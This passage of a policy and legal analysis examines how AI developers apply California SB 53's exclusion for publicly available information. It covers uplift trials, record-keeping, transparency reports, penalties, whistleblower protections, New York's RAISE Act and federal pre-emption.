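Training can also bias the result. Active Site gave everyone the same four-hour course on using AI before assigning them to groups. If only the people with the model had taken the course, any useful hints it gave about the task would have been counted as help from the model. But too little practice can make a model seem less capable than it is. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored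 higher than novices using them.

A developer applying SB 53 needs a trial result for the model without safeguards, because a trial with safeguards measures the product that customers use, not what a thief could do with a copied model. "Safeguards off" can mean different things. Active Site's models ran without safety classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, but switching those off does not remove a model's trained tendency to refuse.

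Finally, models change faster than researchers can test them. METR (2026) reports that companies released four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests are still reliable, but only where a company could tighten its safeguards after release. It also warns that trials may understate a model's effect, because people need time to learn how to use it and other companies may take months to build useful tools around it. A developer releasing a much stronger model at the end of 2026 should therefore not take reassurance from the 2025 result.

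### A gain does not show that the information was new

A trial measures how much a model changes people's performance, but SB 53's exclusion depends on whether similar information is public. Even if all the chocolate chatbot's advice were on one page of a popular baking site, the chatbot's users could still do 10 points better than the control group, because many people in that group never opened the page.

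In OpenAI's trial, too, any benefit from GPT-4 could have come partly from people finding public material faster or writing it up more fully. After examining what participants searched for, OpenAI concluded that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected. It also found that answers written with the model tended to be longer, and that people using only the internet did not always write down all the relevant details they found.

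A trial that finds no gain does not prove that the model's information was public. A model could give novices unpublished advice that they lack the skill to use. Most people in both of Active Site's groups failed the core tasks, so equal completion rates are almost no evidence of where the models' advice came from. A more experienced person might have succeeded with the same advice.

A developer can connect the two questions by adding a group that receives the public sources from the search log. If that group does as well as the chatbot users, the chatbot probably helped mainly by finding the sources. If the chatbot users still do better, the chatbot may be explaining, combining or correcting in ways that the sources do not. Neither result settles whether the information was publicly available in a substantially similar form.

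The evaluator must also consider who fills the binder. Someone who picks the six useful articles out of 200 has already done the selection that, on the whole-answer reading, may distinguish the chatbot's answer from its sources. A fairer binder would hold everything ordinary searchers found, including the useless articles. Comparing people's results with that binder to their results with a second one holding only the six useful articles would show how much of the gain came from selection.

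Trial results are more directly relevant to whether a model would "materially contribute" to harm, but a gain in performance does not raise risk by the same amount. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a future version of Active Site's trial. The forecasters associated a fivefold gain in that trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker also needs materials, money, secrecy and the intention to do harm, and a trial with willing volunteers can't measure these.

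## Recording, reporting and disputing the judgement

SB 53 does not require a developer to record how it applied the public-information exclusion. But a challenge may come years after a model's release, when the staff who made the judgement have left and some of the web pages they relied on have disappeared. A developer that kept no record would then have to reconstruct its reasons.

### What a defensible record holds

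Suppose again that restarting the tower clock is the catastrophe, and that a developer finishes assessing a new chatbot on 1 June 2026. Its record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model tested | The June release, with safeguards off, judged over whole conversations |
| Baseline and date | Public sources other than foundation models, as they stood on 1 June 2026 |
| Sources searched | Free web pages, the library's trade journals and one paid archive; 12 searchers with two hours each |
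| Reading of "similar form" | Whole-answer reading, with the result on the separate-facts reading noted beside it |
| Evidence | Saved pages, two clockmakers' grades and the results of a trial with beginners |
| Conclusion | Winding instructions excluded; the repair plan built from six articles still in scope |
| Dissent | One clockmaker thought any careful beginner could have assembled the plan |
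| Reasons to reopen | A modified model, a lost or new source, a ruling on "similar form", or a real restart |

The date matters because public sources can disappear. If the only website with the winding instructions closes in August, a risk that was excluded in June may come back into scope, even if nobody has changed the chatbot. A developer should recheck the sources it depends on at least once a year, when it has to review its framework anyway.

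The dissenter should state what the disagreement is about. The clockmaker disputes how much skill it takes to combine the articles, and the developer could test that by giving beginners all 200. If a lawyer had objected to the whole-answer reading instead, no experiment would help, and the developer would have to decide how much legal risk to accept.

### From the framework to the transparency report

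The published framework is the best place to define the baseline and "similar form", because the definitions are then fixed before anyone sees a model's results. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, so it has a reason to keep the definitions vague, since each precise one is a commitment it could break.

In early 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the model's safety report. A developer that leaves "similar form" vague and explains it only when it releases a model would invite the same complaint.

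Definitions can also change without readers noticing. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. Those accounts did not fully identify 64% of 392 material changes. For about half of these, the companies named the type of commitment but not how it had changed, and they did not mention the rest. Language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

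In one of Zhu's examples, Google DeepMind changed the baseline in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One version compared progress with "2020–2024 rates" and a later one with "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". SB 53 requires developers to justify a material change like this but not to list changes, so anyone checking a judgement should save the framework that applied on the release date. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, its document for SB 53, lists changes across four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts.

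The developer next publishes a transparency report, which under the AGORA text can be a system card, the document companies usually publish with a new model. A large developer must include a summary of the risk assessments it did under its framework. If it excluded some information before assessing anything, there may be no assessment to summarise, and readers will not learn that it used the exclusion. The developer could prevent this by adding one sentence: "We excluded winding instructions that a public manual gives in the same form, but assessed repair plans that combine several sources."

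The confidential summaries of risk from internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the California Department of Technology. They should also state the baseline. Employees may be using a version without the public product's safeguards, so developers cannot simply copy a judgement about the product into the summary.

### What companies have reported

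Companies report their CBRN results against their own thresholds. Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic did so for its Mythos models and OpenAI for GPT-Rosalind-6.

None of these results alone shows whether the company used SB 53's exclusion. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no stated baseline and no exception for public information, so it can cover help that the Act excludes. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices can too, because its 2021 baseline leaves out newer public sources.

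A company that applies a broader test and reports a serious risk does not need the exclusion. A low result is harder to interpret because the model may have been weak, its safeguards may have worked, or the company may have set aside information it considered public. A reader can tell these apart only if the company reports the model's ability without safeguards, the effect of the safeguards, and anything it excluded.

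### Checking a judgement when the evidence is redacted

A published report about weapons will leave out much of the evidence, often for good reasons. The Act allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, which could matter for tests of nuclear weapons assistance run with the government.

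A developer must describe and justify a redaction where it can do so safely. But it only has to publish a summary, so it can leave out a detail without redacting anything, and then it doesn't have to explain the omission. Outsiders also can't get the internal-use summaries through a public records request.

An outside evaluator with confidential access could check a random sample of the search log. Suppose the log marks 200 claims as public and 10 of them are wrong. Checking 30 claims at random gives the evaluator about an 81% chance of finding at least one mistake, and checking 60 raises that to about 97%. The developer must not choose the sample, because it could then leave out the doubtful claims.

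The developer could also publish a hash of the log when it releases the model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. If the Attorney General obtained the log three years later, a matching hash would show that nobody had changed it since the release, but not that the judgement was right.

SB 53 does not require an independent audit. In 2026 California passed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Recognised auditors would be natural candidates to check a redacted log. ARI objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The criticism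 is fair here because the main evidence for the judgement is usually secret.

### When harm has already happened

If someone restarts the clock with the chatbot's help, the developer has to decide whether this was a "critical safety incident", and the answer may depend on the exclusion for publicly available information. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, which leaves little time to search for public sources from scratch.

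A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the Office of Emergency Services may hear about one from them before it hears from the developer. A developer that decides not to report should write down its reasons at the time. If it is unsure, it can report the event, explain its doubts, and amend the report later.

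### False statements and penalties

A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The statement "Our chatbot poses no catastrophic risk" could be misleading if the developer relied on a disputed reading of the law to exclude information and did not disclose this.

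A statement does not break the rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed six scattered articles were the same as a repair plan would still have to show that the belief was reasonable. A dated record that includes the dissent is good evidence of that, but the record could be used against the developer if it deleted the clockmaker's objection.

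The defence applies only to the ban on misleading statements. It does not expressly protect a developer that honestly misapplies the exclusion and therefore fails to report an incident, publishes an incomplete report or breaches its framework. A court might reduce the penalty for an honest mistake, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation, but good faith may not excuse the violation itself.

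The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered. The Act does not say how to count violations. If a developer repeated one false judgement in a transparency report and four quarterly summaries, the state could argue that there were five violations, with a maximum penalty of $5 million, while the developer would argue that there was only one.

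All frontier developers must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large ones. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a group such as the Midas Project can complain publicly or to the state but cannot bring the case itself.

### Who must show that information was public

The Act does not say who must prove that the exclusion applies. California's Evidence Code generally requires each party to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence, so the answer depends on whether the exclusion is part of the state's claim or a defence for the developer.

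The developer can argue that the state must prove the exclusion for public information does not apply, because the exclusion is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. To show that a company hid such a risk, the state would have to show that the risk existed, and therefore that the information was not public. The state can reply that the definition first sets out what counts and then lists exceptions, and that the party relying on an exception should prove it. The whistleblower provisions expressly place a burden of proof on the developer, but they do not mention this exclusion, so the ordinary rule still applies and neither side is favoured.

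Practical considerations favour the state. It would have to search every library and website to prove that no public source exists, whereas the developer needs to produce only one suitable source. A sensible court could require the developer to identify its sources and then decide on all the evidence whether their form was similar. The court would probably apply the ordinary civil standard of proof, under which a claim must be more likely true than not. A developer should expect to have to prove the whole exclusion, because it will be in a weak position if it has lost its search log.

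A court would probably also expect the developer to produce the evidence for a good-faith defence, because the developer knows what it believed and why.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a developer applied the exclusion too broadly. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the developer has broken the Act.

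The clockmaker who disagreed about the repair plan would therefore not have to be right about "similar form", as long as she had reasonable cause for her belief. Reporting a suspected misleading statement would also help her, because she would not have to show a substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

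Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for the law's whistleblower protections. An engineer who finds a misleading search log may not count as a covered employee if her job does not include handling risk, although California's general whistleblower law may still protect her.

The list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The dispute was not about weapons, but it shows why an employee who doubts a judgement about public information should get legal advice before sending the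 log to an auditor.

### New York's procedure from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act has the same exclusion, but its procedure differs from California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* describe most of the differences.

| Point | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
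|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule agreed with the office |
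| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a fee |
| Whistleblower section for frontier AI | Yes | No |
| Power to make general rules under the law | No | Yes |

The 72-hour deadline makes it more important to prepare the record before release. A developer could hardly recruit searchers, get specialists to grade the sources and settle a disagreement about form in three days. New York's 72-hour period can also start before the developer is certain that an incident occurred, so a developer still debating the exclusion may already be running out of time.

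New York's office can add reporting and publication requirements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The office could therefore require developers to name their baseline or disclose that they relied on the exclusion. A developer operating in both states would probably then do the same in its California report, since one system card can serve both states.

### Enforcement, guidance and federal pre-emption

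California's most prominent investigation so far concerns hacking. After the Hugging Face incident, the state opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that a company broke the law, but the state could use one to obtain a search log that a developer had kept out of its public report.

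Official guidance on the exclusion is more likely to come from New York than from California. FPF explains that earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General make rules about some definitions, but the final Act replaced this with recommendations from the California Department of Technology. The department has invited comments on the three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Its review could bring a new company under SB 53 without clarifying what that company may treat as public information.

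The amendments that OpenAI requested in August 2026 would not clarify it either. Constantin says they would cover models still in training, and conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and others treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. California could require frameworks to state the baseline, and would not need to change the definition of catastrophic risk to do so.

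Congress could override California's and New York's AI laws. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override them, while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). President Trump has also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT warns that California's and New York's could be prime targets.

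In early December 2026 California's SB 53 remained in force, and New York's Act was due to take effect on 1 January. Neither a draft bill nor an order to challenge state laws suspends them, and the non-binding safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in September 2026 do not replace SB 53. SB 53 ceases to apply only "to the extent" that federal law pre-empts it, so even if Congress acts, a developer will have to check which of its duties remain.
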